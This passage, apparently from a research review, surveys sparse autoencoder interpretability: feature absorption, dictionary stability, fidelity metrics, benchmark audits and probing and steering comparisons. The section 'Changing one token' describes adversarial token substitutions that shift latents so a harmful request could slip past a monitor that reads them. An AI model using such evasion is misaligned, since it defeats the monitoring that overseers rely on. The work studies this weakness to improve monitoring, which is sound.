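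Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 per cent.

In GPT-2, a similarity of 0.7 roughly separated the useful additions from the redundant ones, but in Gemma 2 2B the dividing line was nearer 0.4. A Gemma latent with a similarity of 0.5 to its nearest counterpart would count as missing under the usual 0.7 threshold, even though adding it would probably make the reconstruction worse. The threshold may therefore exaggerate the differences between dictionaries for some models.

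Some latents in large dictionaries resemble several latents in a smaller one. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that latents are real units than the expected finding that small dictionaries are incomplete. With coloured shapes, for example, a small dictionary might describe each input with one latent for the colour and one for the shape, while a larger one can use a single latent for each pairing, such as "blue square". The second description is sparser, but "blue square" is not a more basic unit than "blue" and "square".

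Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large dictionary. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the explanations of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time.

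However, the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance of the directions. "Famous German scientist" also describes Max Planck, and the unexplained 45 per cent may include whatever distinguishes Einstein. Latents in a large dictionary are therefore partly combinations of simpler ones, but this experiment doesn't show that they are only combinations. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

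### A letter detector with exceptions

In a larger dictionary, several narrow latents may replace a broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using the first letter of a word, a concept with known answers. They used dictionaries for the model Gemma-2-2B from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. In one dictionary, "starts with L" had split into one latent for capital L and one for lowercase. This kind of splitting does little harm, because a researcher can find both latents and use them together.

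Feature absorption is harder to notice. Latent 6510 in one of the smaller dictionaries seems to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean that it was active on every such word and no others. But it is inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Latent 1085's direction contains a small "starts with S" component, and the latent is active strongly enough to add about as much of that component as latent 6510 normally would. Switching latent 1085 off greatly weakened the model's tendency to give S as the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching it off had no significant effect.

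This happens because training favors sparsity. Let a1 and a2 be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short". The word "short" then has the vector a1 + a2, and any other S word contains a1 alone. Two latents, one for each direction, rebuild "short" with a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent with the direction a1 + a2 rebuilds it with a total of 1, as long as the "starts with S" latent stays inactive. The encoder can keep that latent inactive by computing its strength as the dot product of the word's vector with a1 − a2, which is 1 for other S words and 0 for "short".

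Chanin and colleagues also allow partial absorption, by a degree δ between 0 and 1. If a share p of inputs are "short" and a share q are other S words, the average total strength is

p(2 − δ) + q

The L1 penalty falls as the degree of absorption, δ, rises, while the reconstruction stays perfect, so training with this penalty favours full absorption. If every decoder direction must have length one, the single latent needs a strength of 1.41 instead of 1, which is still less than the total of 2 without absorption.

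Absorption occurred in every language-model dictionary tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latent is inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. Because of absorption, two dictionaries can have "starts with S" latents with nearly identical directions but different exceptions, which a comparison of directions would miss. Some researchers have responded by building a hierarchy into the dictionary, as in *Tree SAE* (2026), which uses the first-letter task as a test.

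### Yellow shovels

A dictionary can also give unstable descriptions of similar inputs. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the latents active on a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", using 200 sequences with up to five adjectives each. If latents worked like a list of properties, the adjective would add some latents and leave the rest active, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. In the paper's main example, a 16,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 3 270M, adding adjectives typically deactivated 20 to 60 per cent of the noun's original latents. Models with up to 27 billion parameters showed broadly similar trends.

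Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, because Matryoshka dictionaries, which should reduce it, behaved much like the others. Some of the lost latents may no longer be needed, since up to about 60 per cent of those in the middle layers had been active at an earlier layer. Autoencoders trained on artificial data did produce sets that added up as expected, provided their dictionaries were large enough.

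Some of the latents could also have switched off correctly. "Shovel" follows an article in one sentence and an adjective in the other, so a latent for nouns that come straight after "a" should switch off. The experiment shows that the list of active latents is not simply a list of the object's properties. It doesn't show that another dictionary would have given a different list, so it is weaker evidence against real features than the seed experiments.

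### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues, whose uniqueness theorem concerns exact dictionaries, also have a theory of the imperfect ones that researchers train. They call it the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active on an input, and rank the M atoms from the most to the least common. For a dictionary with m entries, the tail is the combined probability of all the atoms after the first m:

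T(m) = p(m+1) + p(m+2) + ... + p(M)

Peng and colleagues prove that the dictionary recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. The dictionary must use the right number of active latents, and its error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The atoms' strengths must also vary, and each atom must sometimes appear without each of the others.

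The proof relies on the fact that missing a common atom would make a dictionary's average error too large. A dictionary could contain just the m most common atoms. It would make errors only on inputs with a rarer atom, so its average error would be at most proportional to T(m). Any well-trained dictionary must do about as well. But a dictionary with no good entry for atom i makes errors on many of the inputs that contain it, and if pᵢ is many times larger than T(m), these errors alone are too large. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary recovers rarer atoms too.

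The guarantee is numerically weak. If the probabilities fall off as 1/i², it covers about √m of a dictionary's m atoms, ignoring constants, or 64 atoms out of 4,096 and 362 out of 131,072. Simulated dictionaries recovered far more, but the theorem implies only that some features will persist, not how many.

A second version of the theorem covers hierarchies and predicts that broad features that split in medium-sized dictionaries will reappear in large ones. Suppose a dictionary has only one entry for the concepts "pet", "dog" and "cat". The best entry is mostly "pet", and it is active for both animals. With two entries, the best choice is "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent responds to pets in general. With three entries, the dictionary can represent each concept separately, and the general "pet" latent returns.

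### Three tests on text embeddings

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a whole text into one embedding. They trained TopK dictionaries on 90 million texts, repeatedly doubling the dictionary size from 512 to 131,072 latents and raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128.

They first tested whether the features of small dictionaries persist in larger ones. They matched the latents of each dictionary one to one with those of every larger dictionary, using a similarity threshold of 0.7. Of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6 per cent for Gemini and 69.4 per cent for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they compared latents by the texts on which they were active instead of by their directions, the figures were 59.7 and 66.4 per cent. More common features were more likely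 to persist, as the principle predicts.

They then compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text, such as datasets with and without Wikipedia material. Pairs of dictionaries shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. Principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most, matched in at most 15 per cent of cases and usually in about 1 per cent. They are a weak baseline, because components with similar variance can rotate into one another when the data change slightly. The shared directions could also reflect topics that occur in every collection, even if the models don't build their embeddings from atoms.

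The third test used known hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. At every level, average detection was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. For words starting with "a", the broad feature disappeared and returned as predicted. The table shows how often the most general "a" latent in three of the Gemini dictionaries was active on words starting with each of four longer prefixes.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
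|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each contained part of the "a" direction. But the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest had. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents.

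### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing features of different frequency. A dictionary of 4,096 latents contains mostly common features, while Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries had 8 to 32 times as many latents and so had room for much rarer ones. The recovery principle predicts that the guaranteed share falls as a dictionary grows, and the overlap between seeds did fall. The principle also fits the finding that unstable latents are rarer. It fits less well with Paulo and Belrose's finding that a significant number of orphans were active more often than the latents shared by every run.

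The vectors differ too, since an embedding summarises a whole text, while GPT-2's residual stream must also encode spelling and punctuation, which unstable latents often represent. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test their predictions on residual streams.

The number of active latents is a more serious point of conflict. If dictionaries are unreliable because too few latents are allowed to be active, allowing more should make them agree more. But Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues both found that TopK dictionaries agreed less when more latents were active. Peng and colleagues could reply that those dictionaries already had too many active latents, and that the surplus ones fitted noise differently in each run. Since nobody knows the right number for a language model, the theory is consistent with either result. This is its main weakness until someone can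 determine that number independently.

The same issue affects the evidence on absorption. To show that absorption occurs without an L1 penalty, Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK autoencoder with two active latents per input on 12 artificial features. The probabilities they chose imply an average of 2.14 active features per input, so the autoencoder had slightly too few active latents to represent them all. The recovery principle therefore wouldn't rule out absorption in this case.

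Absorption in large dictionaries also depends on how feature strengths vary. A "short" latent that includes "starts with S" at full strength adds too much of it whenever "short" is the stronger of the two features. The "starts with S" latent would need a negative strength to correct this error, which the autoencoder doesn't allow. Peng and colleagues assume that such cases occur, which is why their theory rules out absorption in a large enough dictionary. In Chanin and colleagues' main example, both features always had strength 1, so absorption caused no such error. When they let the strength of the general feature vary, its latent became weakly active in some cases where it had been inactive.

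### An experiment that could decide

The best test would use the residual stream of one language model and vary the dictionary size, the number of active latents and the random seed together. Average overlap can't settle the question, because a larger dictionary also adds rare latents. The test should therefore track features of a fixed frequency, such as those active on one token in 10,000. If the recovery principle holds, their chance of reappearing under a new seed should approach 100 per cent as the dictionary grows. If latents are only convenient ways to divide the space, that chance should level off well below 100 per cent, or fall as larger dictionaries allow more ways to divide it.

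The researchers would have to fix the rule for choosing the number of active latents before looking at the overlap. They should also compare the texts on which latents are active, since matching directions can hide absorption. In a large enough dictionary, the latent for "starts with S" should be active on "short" again.

The experiment also needs a network with random weights as a control. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on such a version of GPT-2, few latents were stable, although automatic explanations of the latents could still score well. If large dictionaries for an untrained network agreed as closely as those for a trained one, the agreement would reflect the text or the method of training the dictionaries rather than what the network had learned.

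## How much the sparse code loses and whether its names are accurate

Even if two dictionaries agree on every latent, both could leave out the same information, or people could misname the latents. Researchers therefore also measure how much of the original vector a sparse code preserves and how well descriptions of the latents predict the latents' behavior. Getting good scores on these measures has proved easier than establishing what the scores mean.

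### From variance explained to lost computing power

The most common measure of fidelity is the share of variance explained:

1 − (average of |x − x′|²) / (average of |x − m|²)

Here m is the average activation vector. A dictionary that always outputs m scores 0, and one that reconstructs every vector exactly scores 1. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.85 and 0.89 at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and 0.81 in Llama 3 8B, with about 160 active latents. Because the measure squares the errors, even a score of 0.85 means that the typical error is √0.15, or about 39 per cent, of the typical distance between a vector and the average.

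Variance also counts every direction equally, although the model may depend heavily on a direction that varies little. A second test therefore puts the rebuilt vector back into the model and records how much the loss rises. Researchers often convert the result into "loss recovered", which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define in a form equivalent to

(L0 − L′) / (L0 − L)

L is the model's normal loss, L′ is its loss with the rebuilt vector, and L0 is its loss when zeros replace the vector.

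*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that this score gives a false sense of scale. One reply gives the example of a model whose loss is normally 2, but rises to 3 with the rebuilt vector and 13 with zeros. The loss recovered is 10/11, or 91 per cent. But the model's perplexity rises from 7.4 to 20.1, as if it were choosing among nearly three times as many equally likely tokens. The score is high only because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model, which makes the denominator very large.

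Bushnaq prefers to measure the damage by how much computing power it would take to train a new model to the same loss as the model with the dictionary inserted. The best result Bushnaq knew of came from the GPT-4 dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained in 2024. Inserting it made GPT-4 about as good as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Bushnaq guessed that for most other dictionaries the figure was between 1 and 10 per cent of the original computing power, or less, and that inserting dictionaries at several layers would do more damage.

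These estimates are old and hard to update. The conversion requires a curve relating loss to computing power, which is difficult to obtain for most models, and Korznikov and colleagues report variance and loss instead. Researchers have also reduced the added loss by briefly fine-tuning the autoencoder or the language model afterwards. If they fine-tune the language model, however, the dictionary describes a slightly different model from the original.

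Even a dictionary that reconstructs a model's vectors perfectly may describe the model badly. Bushnaq imagines a model that represents 1,000 animals in 50 dimensions, one for each attribute, such as size or furriness. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants, while others respond to anything large. A dictionary of animals and a dictionary of attributes can both rebuild the vectors exactly, but each makes some of the circuits look very complicated. Combining the dictionaries doesn't help, because using both at full strength would count every elephant twice. Someone who knew only the attributes would struggle to recognise the circuit for elephants, even if, as a commenter objects, an elephant in this model is only a bundle of attributes and the attributes may be the real units.

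### What the dictionary leaves out

The missing part of a vector could consist of rare concepts that a larger dictionary would include, or of something that larger dictionaries can't capture. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) investigated this by trying to predict the reconstruction error from the original vector, using existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear map explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance of the error vector, and a weighted sum of the original vector's entries explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's size.

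Errors are linearly predictable if a dictionary simply leaves out part of the space. If it leaves out a unit vector r, for example, the error is (r · x) r, which is linear in x. Errors caused by interference are not linear in this way. In the example with "French", "legal" and "about food", the one-pass encoder's error is zero for each feature alone but not for pairs, and no linear map fits that pattern, even with a constant added.

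In the middle layers, the linearly predictable error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the rest, the nonlinear error, stayed about the same at a given L0. If this trend continues, adding latents will never remove the nonlinear error. The larger this error was, the more it raised the model's loss, in proportion to its size. New autoencoders trained on it fitted it poorly and had less interpretable latents, which suggests that it contains few ordinary features that a larger dictionary would capture. A slower search for the sparse code reduced it only slightly. Predicting it from the sparse codes of earlier layers worked better.

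Engels and colleagues also found that large dictionaries mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones. An auditor can therefore estimate in advance where a dictionary's description will be least complete, but not what it will leave out.

### Eight tests and an audit of them

In addition to reconstruction accuracy, SAEBench tests other qualities people want from a dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues applied it to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs.

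| Test | Procedure | What a good score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Put the rebuilt vector into the model | The code keeps what the model needs for ordinary prediction |
| Automated interpretability | Predict a latent's activity from its description | The description fits the texts |
| Sparse probing | Classify texts using only a few latents | Those latents contain the concept |
| Absorption | Look for first-letter latents with odd exceptions | General latents are intact |
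| RAVEL | Copy latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to change its country but not its language | Related facts have separate latents |
| Unlearning | Push biology latents below zero, then test biology and other subjects | The latents affect biology and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Switch off latents for gender in a biased classifier of professions | A few latents contain the whole unwanted concept |
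| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switch off latents for one class and test the classifiers for every class | Different concepts use different latents |

Designs that reconstructed vectors better at a given sparsity did not reliably do better on the other tests. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed slightly worse than others, but at the usual sparsities they had the best scores for absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Their advantage grew with dictionary size. Absorption helps explain why better reconstruction did not reliably bring better scores, since it makes a code sparser without making the reconstruction worse.

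Gao and colleagues had found a similar conflict, in which no single L0 was best for everything. Allowing more active latents made explanations based on patterns of tokens worse, but it improved the detection of known concepts and confined each latent's effects to fewer output tokens.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from the suite, which Chanin had helped to build, and found problems with the tests themselves. TPP with 50 latents, run on one unchanged autoencoder with five different random seeds, gave an average score of 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. Two single scores would have to differ by about 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With 500 latents, both TPP and SCR scores fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made them worse.

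Chanin then used artificial data with 16,384 known features. At its standard setting, SCR scored a dictionary made from the true features below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. The standard TPP score barely correlated with how closely a dictionary's directions matched the true ones. Chanin recommends dropping both tests, which removes two of the five results in favour of Matryoshka autoencoders. Their good scores for absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing are still some evidence for them, although the audit did not cover absorption.

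Sparse probing was the most trustworthy test, especially a newer version with 113 datasets instead of five. On the artificial data, dictionaries with more accurate directions generally scored higher. But the scores reached their ceiling early. With 16 latents, nearly every trained dictionary detected single features with over 99 per cent accuracy, even though the average similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When Chanin compared four closely related Matryoshka autoencoders, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The suite can therefore reveal large differences between designs, but it is of little use for judging small improvements.

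### Accurate descriptions of an untrained network

Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each latent from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. They then gave the description to a second copy of the model, along with 100 new passages, half of which activated the latent, and asked it which ones did. The score is the share of passages it classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. In a variant called fuzzing, individual tokens are marked and the second copy has to decide which marks are in the right place. This tests whether the description explains where in a passage the latent is active.

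Either score can be high even if the language model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared scored close to chance.

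The control suggests why the random networks did so well. A random network still turns the token "dog" into a similar vector each time, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for it. "The word dog" is then an accurate description of that latent, although the network has learned nothing about dogs. Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random models differed in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if latents there represented more abstract concepts, while latents in random models continued to respond to one or a few tokens.

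According to a commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Samuel Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automated description method. Other experiments support this reply. Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference between a trained one-layer model and a randomised one, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smaller models. In chess models, earlier work by Karvonen and others found much more meaningful structure after training than before. So a dictionary of a trained model may well contain learned concepts, but a high average description score is not enough to show that it does.

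### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested the autoencoders instead of the language model. They began with artificial vectors of 100 numbers, each a sum of about 20 active features out of 3,200. Each autoencoder also had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them and BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200.

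Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. This is doubtful, because their features were unusually crowded and those in real models might be less so. Even ignoring its constants, the compressed-sensing formula requires 20 × ln(3,200/20), or about 100 dimensions, which is all their vectors had. Interference on each reading has a standard deviation of roughly √(20/100), or 0.45, compared with 0.16 in the earlier example of 100 active concepts in 4,096 dimensions. The experiment still shows that dictionaries can explain almost the same share of variance while recovering very different shares of the features.

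For real activations, they trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values. One version froze the decoder, which holds the dictionary directions, and another froze the encoder, which holds the directions used to read each latent. In a "soft-frozen" version, the dictionary directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table gives the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

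| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Editing facts (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88 for its descriptions, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained autoencoders, but they use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on all of them. Across three model layers and two designs, the trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

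The soft-frozen dictionary is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the typical similarity between random directions is about 0.02, so a latent has plenty of freedom to learn. Its encoder is unconstrained, and the encoder determines which texts activate the latent and therefore how people describe it. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30 per cent of latents had a description score above 0.7. However, this objection doesn't refute the result. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.95, the soft-frozen version's probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and its editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

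The weakness is partly in the tests. Among 73,728 latents, a few are likely to correlate with almost any concept by chance. RAVEL's score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19, the trained autoencoders scored 0.51 and the frozen ones between 0.49 and 0.51. These scores are all close to 0.5, so the test had almost no difference to detect. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

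### Changing one token

An accurate name should also still apply after small changes to the text that don't affect the concept. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, used an automated search to change a text's active latents as much as possible by replacing one token or adding one at the end. In other trials, they tried to make the latents resemble those of an unrelated text. They tested dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 on four datasets, with 200 pairs of texts for each combination of model, dictionary and dataset.

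The attacks succeeded in most settings without noticeably changing the language model's own activations. In one example, replacing one token doubled the overlap between the active latents of two unrelated texts. An attacker might use such changes to hide a harmful request from a monitor that reads latents. Li and colleagues conclude that the latents may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing.

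Thresholds can turn a small change in the vector into a larger one in the code. If a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 0.5 and its reading falls from 0.51 to 0.49, its strength falls from 0.51 to 0. A monitor that used the reading before the threshold would register a change of only 0.02.

The test assumes that replacing one token changes a text's meaning only slightly. This is often false, since changing "good" to "bad" in a film review should switch off a latent for praise. The model's activations hardly moved, which makes a change in meaning a less likely explanation for most of the results, but a fairer test would also check that people still considered the concept present. Li and colleagues distinguish attacks from cooperative uses, in which nobody is trying to mislead the reader. Their results are a much more serious problem for monitoring than for exploring a model's behaviour on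 ordinary text.

### Separating concepts better than the original vector

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, provide evidence for sparse codes. They compared latents with the individual entries of Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors on five datasets of labelled texts. For each latent or entry, they measured how much its activations differed between concepts, such as positive and negative reviews. A score of 0 means the activations look the same for every concept, and 1 means they don't overlap at all. For example, an on-off latent that is active for 80 per cent of positive reviews and 20 per cent of negative ones scores 0.53.

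| Dataset | Original vector | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| AG News topics | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Emotions | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| DBpedia topics | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The sparse codes separated the concepts better on every dataset, and let the researchers remove a concept more precisely when they only partly suppressed the relevant activations. But making the codes sparser did not always help. On SST-2, reducing the active latents from 116 to 55 lowered the separation score by 18 per cent.

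The scoring method favours sparse codes, however, because it gives a latent a perfect score if all its activations belong to one concept, even if it is active only once. For example, a latent that is active for just one of 1,000 positive reviews and none of 1,000 negative ones scores 1. It would score about 0.02 if the method treated it as "on" for that review and "off" for all the others. The residual stream's individual entries are also a weak comparison, since they need not mean anything. MLP neurons would be a more informative comparison, and so would a sparse code built from random directions. In Benson and colleagues' test on satellite embeddings, such a code was about as selective as a learned one.

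### What a trustworthy evaluation needs

A test that scores dictionaries should first work on artificial data whose true features are known. The dictionary made from those features should get the best score, and damaging it should lower the score. SCR would have failed this check if it had been run before anyone used SCR to compare real dictionaries. The artificial data should also vary in how crowded the features are, how often they occur and which ones occur together, since a method that works in one setting may fail in another.

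On real models, researchers need two kinds of random baseline. A partly frozen autoencoder shows whether a score depends on the autoencoder's learned directions, and a randomised language model shows whether it depends on what the language model has learned. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their frozen versions on the same data as any new design, using several seeds, and comparing the results test by test. Measures of agreement between seeds also need a random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited computing power, training can look finished when judged by reconstruction while the similarity between dictionaries is still within 1.5 per cent of that between random ones.

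Knowing when a latent is active is not enough to tell what it does, so its effect needs a separate test. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual latents in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed. They compared the rebuilt vector with and without the latent, so that they would not mistake reconstruction error for the latent's effect. Across the three designs they tested on Gemma-2-2B, few latents changed the output in the same direction every time.

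Such inconsistency doesn't necessarily mean that the name is wrong. Latents involved in recalling a city's country often had effects confined to a few directions, but those involved in copying an earlier word had widely scattered effects. The scatter is expected, because a copying latent should support "enlarged" in one prompt and a different word in the next. A good causal test would use the latent's name and the prompt to predict which token's score will change, and then remove the latent to check.

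## Which works better for detecting, steering and discovering concepts

Most people use these methods to detect a concept in a text, steer a model towards or away from one, or discover concepts that nobody has thought to look for. Dense vectors fitted to labelled examples usually work better for detection. For steering, results from 2025 and 2026 have narrowed the gap between sparse latents and trained methods, although a plain prompt still works better than the latents. Sparse codes look most promising for discovery, but researchers have made fewer direct comparisons there.

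### Detecting a known concept

Sparse codes should help with detection most when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable. A linear probe for Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, one for each entry of the activation vector. With only 20 labelled examples, infinitely many choices of weights classify every example correctly, and many of them fail on new text. If a dictionary already has a latent for the concept, fitting the probe only requires identifying that latent.

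Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse latents with dense vectors on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the yes and no examples, and fitted a logistic probe to those. The methods they applied to the dense vector included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. They scored every method by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

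They then imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on each task and keeps whichever does best on validation data. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the practitioner chose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having sparse probes as an option slightly lowered the average score. An extra method can lower the final score because a weaker method sometimes does better on the validation data by luck.

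The harder conditions didn't help the sparse probes either.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding sparse probes |
| Imbalance | From 5 to 95 per cent of examples with the concept | No average gain from adding sparse probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | No meaningful gain over dense logistic regression |
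| Shifted data | Eight tasks with changes such as a new language or altered names | Sparse probes often generalised worse than dense logistic regression |

The dense and sparse probes used the same labels. The dense probes used five kinds of classifier and the sparse probes only one, but this doesn't explain why the dense probes did better, because dense logistic regression by itself beat the sparse probes on average in every condition.

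Readable descriptions of latents made it possible to improve some sparse probes by pruning them. On three of the shifted tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank a probe's eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight. Dense vectors can't be pruned this way because their entries have no descriptions. However, when the researchers used sparse probes to find misleading correlations and badly labelled data, simple dense methods gave similar results.

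In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure on a task closer to safety work. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of request, including jailbreaks. A dense linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. No single latent fit the training examples well. A probe on about 20 latents did, but it was distinctly worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

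The team also trained a dense probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the original vectors. This probe also did significantly worse on unfamiliar requests than one trained on the original vectors. It could draw on every latent, so choosing too few latents can't be the whole explanation. The autoencoder had apparently discarded some of the information that identifies harmful intent.

A dictionary can lack a latent for something even when it rebuilds the vectors almost perfectly. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied PolarBERT, a model trained on data from the IceCube neutrino telescope in Antarctica. PolarBERT summarises each event in 256 numbers, which another component uses to estimate where the neutrino came from. A linear probe on these numbers predicted the error of that estimate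 with an AUC of 0.925, but none of the dictionary's 1,024 latents passed the researchers' tests for the same quantity. Because the dictionary explained 99.4 per cent of the variance, the information is probably still in the sparse code, but spread over several latents.

This comparison is less even than the one by Kantamneni and colleagues. The probe was trained on labels and could combine all 256 numbers, while each latent was tested on its own. Each latent also had to keep working after the researchers matched events on properties such as total light and number of pulses, which ruled out latents that only tracked one of those properties.

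### Steering towards a concept

The best-known comparison of steering methods is AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It tests detection and steering, with 500 concepts for each, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the steering test, a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the user's instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The table gives averages for some of the methods.

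| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights, and ReFT-r1 trains a single direction for both detection and steering. Prompting steered best, followed by the fine-tuning methods, with sparse latents far behind. But the difference-in-means direction scored only 0.074 higher than the latents, while scores for dense directions ranged from 0.098 to 0.543, so how researchers fitted a direction mattered more than whether it came from a dictionary. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as the best method but steered worse than any other in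 the table. This would be expected if the best direction for detecting a concept differs from the one along which the network writes it.

Latents chosen by label scored low on detection partly because the comparison was unequal. Wu and colleagues chose them using only published descriptions, which they cautioned might be inaccurate, while the difference in means and the linear probe used labelled examples. When they used labelled examples to choose the latent as well, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score did not improve.

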